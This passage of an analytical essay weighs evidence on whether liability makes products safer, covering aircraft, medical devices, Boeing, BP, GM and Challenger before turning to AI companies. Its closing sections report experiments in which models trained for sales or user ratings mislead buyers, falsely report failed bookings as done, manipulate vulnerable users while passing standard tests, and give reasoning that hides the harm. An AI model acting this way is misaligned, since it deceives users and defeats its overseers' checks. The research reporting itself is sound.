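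Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the law, and adjusted for differences between models and for the normal effects of ageing. When owners lost the right to sue, a plane's yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. The fall was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after 1994. When Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, which makes it less likely that something else about old planes caused the fall.

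The result shows how pilots and owners responded, not that liability makes products more dangerous. A manufacturer settles the design before it sells a plane, so it could do little to change an 18-year-old aircraft when the right to sue ended. Pilots could change how they flew, and night flying fell by about two-thirds in the main estimate, from a low base. Owners also retired some planes.

Helland and Tabarrok reasoned that bad weather strikes careful and careless pilots alike, so they also looked at accidents that officials blamed on weather alone. In those accidents, pilots who could not sue were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected within the past year.

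The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that users take more care when they can't recover their losses from the manufacturer. It can't show whether manufacturers design safer planes when they expect lawsuits, because Helland and Tabarrok chose planes whose design was already fixed.

Liability also affected whether manufacturers sold small planes at all. Cessna had stopped making them because of liability and resumed soon after the 1994 law. In a 2008 study that Polinsky and Shavell cite, Randy Nelson and James Drews found that strict liability had raised the accident rate by reducing sales of new planes, which left people flying older, more dangerous ones.

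### Research spending

A company that expects lawsuits might spend more on research to make its products safer, or it might stop developing anything that could lead to a claim. Viscusi and Michael Moore looked for both responses among large American companies in the 1980s by comparing what each spent on liability insurance with what it spent on research. According to Viscusi, research spending rose with liability costs at low and moderate levels but declined as those costs became very high relative to sales.

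This pattern fits the idea that moderate liability encourages improvement and extreme liability drives companies out of the market. But the study compares different companies and doesn't track how a company responded when its liability changed. Viscusi and Moore found that industries with rapid technological change had high liability costs relative to sales, so research may also have led to lawsuits, by producing unfamiliar products that courts distrust. Viscusi says that cause and effect are difficult to separate here. Research spending is a poor measure of safety too, because companies can spend the money on features unrelated to safety.

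Viscusi gives more weight to a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who compared American states that limited liability between 1981 and 2000 with states that didn't. They concluded that the reforms had, on balance, prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths. They argue that liability raises the price of goods and services that protect people, so people buy fewer of them. However, they counted all non-motor-vehicle accidental deaths, many of which had nothing to do with a defective product. States also chose when to change their laws, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

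### Medical implants

Liability can lead companies to stop supplying materials for a product even when they had no part in designing it. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had much more money. Makers of breast implants and their silicone suppliers were in similar trouble. Suppliers of plastics and silicone began to withdraw from the implant market, where they earned only a small part of their income.

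Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect of liability on new inventions by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the lawsuits concerned those directly. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms' patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This makes it less likely that the decline came from patients losing interest in implants.

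DuPont and the other suppliers did not cut their own research on plastics. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had not helped design or make an implant. Implant patents recovered gradually four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo's comparisons with other devices and with foreign firms make their study stronger evidence of cause and effect than Viscusi and Moore's. But it measures the number of inventions and does not establish whether patients were safer or worse off overall. It shows most clearly what happened when the risk of liability fell on a supplier that had little to gain from the market and little control over the final product. Galasso and Luo suggest that something similar could happen in AI and robotics, where small companies may depend on a few large suppliers. A developer that sells its model to thousands of other businesses might stop serving hospitals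 rather than try to make the model safer for them.

### Medical devices after a lawsuit

More recent work comes closer to measuring safety. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading makers of medical devices between 1995 and 2020. They identified 37 mass litigations, comprising 215,483 cases, against 16 of the firms. During a litigation, which usually lasted about seven years, the firm introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected category. It did not slow down in other categories, and its rate of new products in the affected category recovered soon after the cases ended.

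Galasso and Luo measured safety by the reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions that manufacturers and hospitals send to the US Food and Drug Administration. Devices introduced after a lawsuit had fewer and less severe reports than those introduced before it, and the firms' patents dealt more often with safety problems afterwards. This is some of the most direct evidence that companies respond to lawsuits by improving their products. It isn't conclusive, because lawyers tend to sue over a firm's worst devices, and the next ones might have been better even if nobody had sued.

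Legal advice may explain the slowdown during litigation. Galasso and Luo note that in some states a plaintiff can use a company's redesign as evidence that the original product was defective. Lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before changing a product while a case is open. An AI developer could receive the same advice about retraining a model, so a lawsuit might delay the change it was supposed to encourage.

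Lawsuits also depended on what the public could find out. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA kept some reports about 100 categories of device in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo compared these with the published reports and found that public access to such information significantly affected whether a device led to litigation. This supports the concern that liability does little about failures that nobody outside the company can see.

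Parker Rogers has compared regulation with liability more directly. In a Cato Institute summary of a 2023 paper, he describes what happened when the FDA stopped requiring moderate testing before sale for certain lower-risk devices, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing. The change exposed their makers to more litigation. These devices then had significantly lower rates of reported harm than similar devices whose rules hadn't changed.

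Large firms improved the most, as Shavell's account of judgment-proof companies predicts. Some rates of harm increased for higher-risk devices that moved from strict to moderate testing.

Rogers's results are among the best evidence that the threat of lawsuits can improve a product before anyone sues. But the companies were freed from testing rules at the same time as they were exposed to more claims. A firm that no longer had to pay for official tests could have spent the money on better engineering. The difference between large and small firms makes liability a more likely explanation, though large firms may also have had more to lose from a bad reputation.

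### Doctors and hospitals

Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over careless treatment in a military hospital, but their families can, which allows a rare comparison between care with and without liability. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used this difference, along with the closure of some military hospitals, which sent patients to civilian ones where everyone could sue. It estimated that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, and found no measurable harm to those patients. This suggests that some of what doctors do for fear of lawsuits has little medical value.

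Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that hospital safety gradually declined after five states limited damages for pain and suffering in the mid-2000s. They compared these states with states that did not change their laws, using standard measures of preventable harm such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery. Kinds of harm that seldom lead to a lawsuit also became more common.

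Both findings could be right. A military hospital also treats people who can sue, so it still has a reason to keep up precautions that protect everyone, such as infection control. Frakes and Gruber's comparison of patients within the same hospital would not measure the benefit of those precautions. A state limit on damages reduces the pressure on whole hospitals. The gradual decline in many kinds of safety is what one would expect if hospitals slowly relaxed their general standards.

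The comparison between states is probably more relevant to AI developers, because training affects all of a model's users, just as infection control affects all of a hospital's patients. But states differ in more ways than patients in one hospital do, so Zabinski and Black's result is more open to other explanations.

### Too few catastrophes to count

All of these methods need many accidents to compare. Suppose a change in the law reduces accidents by 11%, as in the aircraft study. A researcher who simply compares equal periods before and after the change needs about 1,200 accidents in the first period to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the effect from random variation. Small aircraft have enough accidents for this. Helland and Tabarrok's data include 1,778 in 1993 alone.

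A larger effect takes fewer accidents to detect, but still far more catastrophes than anyone could accept. Suppose a new law led developers to adopt the precaution that cuts a developer's yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. To have the same 80% chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need a period with about 47 such disasters before the law and an equally long period after it, with half as many expected. Before the law, ten developers would together cause one disaster every ten years on average, so each period would have to last about 470 years, and AI would have to stay much the same throughout.

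Researchers could instead study common, minor accidents, but the results may not apply to rare, severe ones. In the aircraft study, Helland and Tabarrok found a fall only in minor accidents, and none in those that destroyed or substantially damaged a plane. They put little weight on the size of the difference, because it implied that minor accidents had almost vanished. But they offer a plausible explanation for it, which is that pilots already had strong reasons to avoid a serious crash, so losing the right to sue changed only how they dealt with smaller risks.

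In Rogers's study, safety improved most at companies too large to escape their debts through bankruptcy. A big enough catastrophe would bankrupt any AI developer, so liability could give developers less incentive to prevent catastrophes than to prevent smaller harms.

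## What accident investigations show about rare failures

After a disaster, official investigators can read a company's emails and question its engineers. Unlike accident statistics, their reports show what people inside the company knew and what they did about it. Boeing, BP and General Motors (GM) each left a deadly fault in place for years, even though each had enough money to be worth suing, customers who could go elsewhere and a regulator watching it.

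### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX, an update of a plane first certified in 1967, to compete with the new Airbus A320neo. One of its selling points was that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it after a short computer course, without expensive flight simulator sessions. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a 2011 contract obliged Boeing to take at least $1 million off the price of each plane for Southwest Airlines if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more planes, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

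The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air.

Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training influenced several decisions. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". That year an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers rejected it, partly for its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds.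 Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and FAA officials who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing had evidence of the danger by then. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but no rule required it to tell the FAA, and the committee found no sign that it did. In 2015 an employee asked whether a single faulty sensor could set MCAS off. In 2016 an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague said he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight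 the system and gradually lose the plane's balance, which is roughly what happened in both crashes. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who had approved the redesign, told the committee he hadn't known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had responded so slowly.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, triggered the flight-control software MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure killed all 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

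In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. The Southwest discount was so much smaller that, even on all 391 planes, it would have been worth giving if simulator training and the design changes it allowed had cut the chance of such a loss by a little over two percentage points. The full commercial cost of requiring the training would have been higher, since other airlines might have chosen Airbus. But Boeing knew from the contract how much it would owe per plane, whereas the larger loss depended on a failure that it assumed pilots could handle.

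The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the plane's certification complied with the rules. Others made mistakes too. The crew that flew the Lion Air plane the day before the crash regained control by switching off the power to the stabiliser, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log. The documents show fairly clearly that the training goal affected how Boeing presented MCAS and which safety features it rejected. They are weaker evidence that the goal is why MCAS depended on a single sensor.

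### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005 workers were restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At one point the liquid stood at 158 feet while the control system showed about 8 feet. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a stack, and the vapour caught fire, probably from an idling pickup truck. The explosion injured more than 170 people and killed 15 contractors, who were in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment.

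The CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, traced the disaster to decisions that BP and the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, had made over many years. BP told its refineries to cut their budgets by 25% in 1999 and asked Texas City for another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The refinery's manager won back less than half of the second cut. The stack's design dated from the 1950s and had no flare to burn off escaping vapour. Amoco replaced the stack with similar equipment in 1997, again without connecting a flare. BP engineers proposed connecting one in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

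BP's managers judged safety mostly by the injury rate, which counts events such as falls and vehicle accidents. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, the rate at Texas City had fallen by 70%. But the measures related to explosions were getting worse. Falls and explosions have different causes, so a refinery can get better at preventing falls while explosions become more likely.

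| Measure at Texas City | Change before the explosion | Did it count towards bonuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | Fell by 70% | Yes |
| Releases of hazardous material | Rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 | No |
| Completion of tasks to prevent fires, explosions and leaks | Fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 | Not after 2003 |

The manager responsible for preventing major accidents said that the completion rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a job with several tasks would predict this, though tight budgets could also have slowed the work.

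The refinery had many warnings. The unit's stack had released flammable material eight times before, and the CSB found that only two of those releases had led to a safety investigation. Three workers died at the site in 2004, and BP still raised its bonuses. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe. Workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts. The consultants explained that injuries counted against managers while they were in the job, but the results of neglecting equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch".

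A business plan for BP's Texas City refinery, dated 15 March 2005, warned that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". BP's executives had considered intervening at the refinery but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

BP also asked an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that staff at all five had tolerated serious departures from safe practice, and that the injury figures had given BP false confidence. The panel was more cautious than the CSB about BP's safety spending. It lacked the evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funds from safety, but it concluded that the company had not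 always provided enough. Because the panel did not try to find the cause of the explosion, its report is better evidence about BP's usual practices than about the explosion itself.

BP could pay its victims at Texas City, where its refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004. The federal workplace safety regulator fined the company $21 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history but only about 2% of that profit. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig BP was leasing, killed 11 workers. Company executives were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work.

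### Bonuses for low injury rates

Rewarding a low injury rate may also hide injuries. A worker whose team will lose a bonus if he reports a sprained wrist has a reason to keep quiet, and managers who see fewer reports can't easily tell whether there were fewer injuries. Texas City's 2005 plan listed incidents going unreported "in fear of consequences" among the site's main risks.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found few studies of how safety bonuses affect injury reporting, and the two that tested for an effect found none. Some of the 50 experts and officials the office interviewed nevertheless thought that bonuses based on injury rates could discourage reporting, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (2012). An estimated 25% of American manufacturers had some kind of safety incentive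 programme in 2010.

GAO distinguished these bonuses from rewards for useful behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard. Similarly, an AI developer that pays a team according to how few failures its model shows in testing gives the team a reason to test less thoroughly, while paying people for finding failures gives them a reason to look harder.

### General Motors' ignition switch

A misunderstanding caused much of the harm from GM's faulty ignition switches. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other cars turned too easily, so the engine could cut out while the car was moving. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014) summarised for the US Senate an investigation that GM had hired Valukas to carry out. His team interviewed more than 230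 witnesses.

GM's engineers knew about the stalling when the Cobalt went on sale, but they did not regard it as a safety problem. The engineers who investigated it in 2004 and 2005 didn't realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags. Committees therefore debated whether a repair was worth its cost. The threat of damages had little effect on the debate because nobody involved thought that lives were at stake.

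In 2006 Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the weak switch, approved a stronger one but kept the old part number, so anyone who looked up the part would conclude that every model year had the same switch. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes an investigator who noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether the switch had changed. When asked in 2009, DeGiorgio denied changing it, and he later said he did not remember authorising the change. According to Insurance Journal (2014), other engineers had received emails describing the new part but apparently did not grasp their importance.

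By 2011 GM knew that the airbags were failing in a pattern and that the switch might be responsible. Its outside lawyers warned that it might have to pay punitive damages for neglecting the problem for so long, but Valukas found that the company still showed no urgency. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer made the breakthrough by taking two switches apart and finding that they were different. GM took another 10 months to begin recalling the cars. It initially linked 13 deaths to the switch, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

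A lawsuit therefore uncovered what GM's own investigators had missed for years, which supports Goldberg and Zipursky's argument that lawsuits can expose hidden dangers. The case gives much weaker support to the idea that the threat of a lawsuit makes a company look for those dangers, because GM received the warning about punitive damages and changed little.

GM commissioned the investigation and had an interest in its result. According to Automotive Fleet, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that Valukas had found no cover-up and no evidence that any employee had traded safety against cost. The Center for Auto Safety, in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014), accused him of omitting documents that showed senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. If that is right, ignorance is less of an excuse for GM's delay than Valukas suggested.

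### Calculation and habit

Many people imagine that companies cause disasters by working out that deaths are cheaper than repairs. The usual example is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In the popular account, Ford calculated that paying victims would cost less than an $11 fix to each car.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo with the $11 figure was about cars that leak fuel when they roll over, and its totals covered the whole American market. Ford had prepared it for the federal safety regulator and used that agency's value for a human life, about $200,000. The regulator had counted 27 deaths in Pinto fires after rear-end collisions, far fewer than the hundreds in some press reports. Schwartz still accepted that Ford had rejected safer designs for the tank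 partly to save money.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped past rubber seals called O-rings in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find a cynical calculation behind the loss, but *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers gradually came to accept damage to the seals. The design was not supposed to let hot gas damage them at all. When engineers found a damaged O-ring after the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981, they analysed it, decided that a safety margin remained and flew again. As more damage appeared, they widened the range they considered acceptable.

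Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from what a design or rule requires, nothing terrible happens, and they come to treat the departure as normal. The engineers mostly followed NASA's procedures and could justify each step by the one before it, so punishing rule-breakers would not have stopped them.

Past success was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger's last mission was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the programme would still have had about a 38% chance of completing the first 24 without one.

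Texas City had a similar history. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its main gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and operators did not report it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan's nuclear industry, which kept up formal compliance in the years before the 2011 Fukushima disaster but practised "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts. An AI developer could drift into the same habit if each new model showed some mildly deceptive behaviour in testing and no serious harm followed its release.

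The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the weather was too cold for the O-ring seals. Managers were not convinced, partly because O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights in both warm and cold weather. A presidential commission later pointed out that this comparison left out the flights without damage. When those flights are included, O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

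Like the comparison that misled those managers, accident inquiries include only cases with damage. Boeing, BP and GM all had disasters, but many companies with tight deadlines and badly designed bonuses have never had one to investigate. The inquiries can therefore show how strong incentives fail, but not how often they do.

### Industries that became very safe

Commercial aviation is a useful comparison because it has the same kinds of commercial pressure and a much better safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

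Airlines and aircraft makers could be sued throughout those decades, so liability alone is unlikely to explain a 39-fold improvement. Better engines, navigation and pilot training helped. The industry also developed ways to learn from failures even when nobody sued.

One of these is shared reporting of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that pilots, air traffic controllers and others could report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for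 unintentional violations that people report promptly. This gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes, whereas workers at Texas City feared punishment. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports are more useful for finding hazards than for measuring how common they are.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, has been fully separate from the FAA's parent department since 1975. US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This reduces the conflict that Galasso and Luo described in medical devices, where lawyers urge companies to be careful about improving a product while a case is open.

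Regulators also examine a design before anyone flies in it. Kierans and colleagues cite DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that requires developers to document their work throughout a program's life so that authorities can audit it. They argue that such rules have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. This is plausible but hard to test, because every large manufacturer follows the rules.

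The MAX exposed a weakness in this system. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf, but at least four of them knew about the test pilot's 10-second response and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that in the FAA's survey of its own safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

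The US Navy's nuclear programme has a strong safety record without commercial incentives. It sells nothing, and American law generally bars sailors from suing the government over injuries in service. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel called the programme's record exemplary and noted that its warships had travelled more than 128 million miles since 1953. The praise is not independent, because it appears in the report's biography of a panel member who had directed the programme. Still, the programme suggests that an organisation can take great care with a dangerous technology without the threat of damages.

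AI developers would find aviation's methods harder to use. Airlines fly similar aircraft tens of millions of times a year, and a crash is impossible to miss. AI models change every few months, and a harmful answer may leave no visible trace. Even a developer that finds a bad disposition may not know how to train it away.

### Safety culture at AI companies

Most of what the public knows about safety culture at AI developers comes from former employees. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI more capable than humans, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more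 to do.

That same month, journalists reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports. Such agreements can stop people from giving the kind of warning that investigators later find in a company's files.

The complaints have continued. According to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

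These statements deserve some weight because all three people had worked inside the companies, and Robinson's job gave him a close view of how OpenAI described its own risks. But people who resign in protest are not a random sample of the staff. A general complaint also can't show whether managers ignored a specific warning, the way the documents from Boeing and BP do. A better-documented episode came in 2025, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users, despite the doubts of staff who had checked its tone.

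No AI developer appears to have published anything as revealing as the survey of 1,080 workers at Texas City. The closest substitutes are outside assessments. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so it is better evidence of their policies than of whether they listen to engineers who bring bad news. Kierans and colleagues add that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, when outside regulators can't see what goes wrong.

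A California law signed in September 2025 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers involve harm that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law does not cover most smaller errors and near misses of the kind pilots report to NASA.

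## Experiments that train models on commercial goals

A manager's decision changes a model only when it leads engineers to train the model differently. Researchers can reproduce that training step on a small scale. They train an existing model towards a goal such as making sales, and compare its behaviour before and after.

Training can set a disposition quite precisely when engineers can express it as a formula. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. All of them avoided risk, to varying degrees. They then retrained one model to have specific levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. A company that wants an honest sales agent has no such formula for honesty, but it can easily count sales, so it may reward sales and hope that the agent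 stays honest.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to honesty when a model learns to compete for an audience. They used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes). For the sales task, the experiment worked like this:

1. The model reads a real product description and writes two sales pitches, under instructions to stay true to the description.
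2. Another model, GPT-4o mini, plays 20 shoppers with different personalities. Each shopper comments on the pitches and picks one.
3. El and Zou keep the pitch that most shoppers chose and train the model to write more like it. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the shoppers' comments.
4. After training on 1,024 products, the model writes pitches for 1,024 new ones. The simulated shoppers compare these with the untrained model's pitches, and GPT-4o checks both sets for misrepresentation.

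They did the same with campaign messages based on candidates' biographies and with social media posts based on news articles. The trained models usually won more customers, votes and likes. Harmful behaviour also rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered two models, two training methods and five kinds of harm. The table gives the rates for models trained with text feedback.

| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
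|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's rate fell after the same training, even though its posts became more popular. The trained Llama still produced more disinformation than the trained Qwen.

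GPT-4o labeled a post "disinformation" only if it contained a number that was not in the source. One such post raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, from 78 to 80. That is a real error, but this check would miss a false claim that contained no number.

The sales result is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The 14.0% rise was from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks the trained and untrained models had identical rates.

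Qwen's misleading pitches increased by 40% or more, from a very low base, while its sales hardly changed. The extra claims therefore did little to win customers, and some of the increase may come from the retraining itself rather than from competition. Training another copy on random pitches would have helped to separate these effects, but El and Zou compared only untrained models and models trained on the winning pitches.

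They also had 38 people compare pairs of pitches for 49 products. The participants preferred the pitch from a trained version of Llama in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which is close to the result with simulated shoppers. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing, but the statistical test overstates how certain the result is, because each person made many of the choices. The result doesn't show that people preferred the pitches because they were misleading.

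El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The trained models again won more often, but harm, counted the same way as before, rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales increased in every comparison, while encouragement of unsafe acts fell in three out of four.

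Together, the results from the two audiences are reasonable evidence that training on popularity tends to make small models somewhat less accurate, even when they are instructed to be accurate. The results don't support a general estimate of how much accuracy falls.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Developers can also train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are free, and they track user satisfaction, which the company already cares about. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from such ratings. They had a version of Llama that already had safety training talk to simulated users. They then trained it to produce more replies like those that earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that earned a thumbs-down, and repeated the process with the new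 model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When users wondered whether to try something dangerous, it learned to leave out the risks. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

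At first, every simulated user rewarded this kind of reply. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy, so they ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded it. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice.

Suppose 98 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to good advice, and the other two only to encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the users apart and gives each group what it prefers gets all 100. This last model would look like an improvement in an A/B test because more users are satisfied with it.

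The background notes on the susceptible users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to find. But the model still learned to target these users when the notes did not call them gullible.

Standard tests often failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and many scored no worse than before, even when all users had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users had done so, there was no difference in scores. This is expected, since general tests contain few prompts that resemble a conversation with a susceptible user.

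Two remedies had mixed results:

- **More safety training.** Williams and colleagues mixed in standard examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the published tests. A developer that relied on those tests would have believed that the remedy had worked.
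- **Filtering.** Another model removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it replaced one fault with another. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

The model's explanations changed too. When the researchers asked a model trained on the therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Someone checking the reasoning for bad intentions could easily have been reassured.

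The 2% was an assumption about users, so the experiment shows what training could do if a few users rewarded harmful replies, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. They also expected training over conversations of up to ten steps to produce worse manipulation, but found no significant increase over shorter conversations. They attributed this to unstable training.

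### Why users reward flattery

There is better evidence that real people reward sycophancy, a milder fault. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is in models. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

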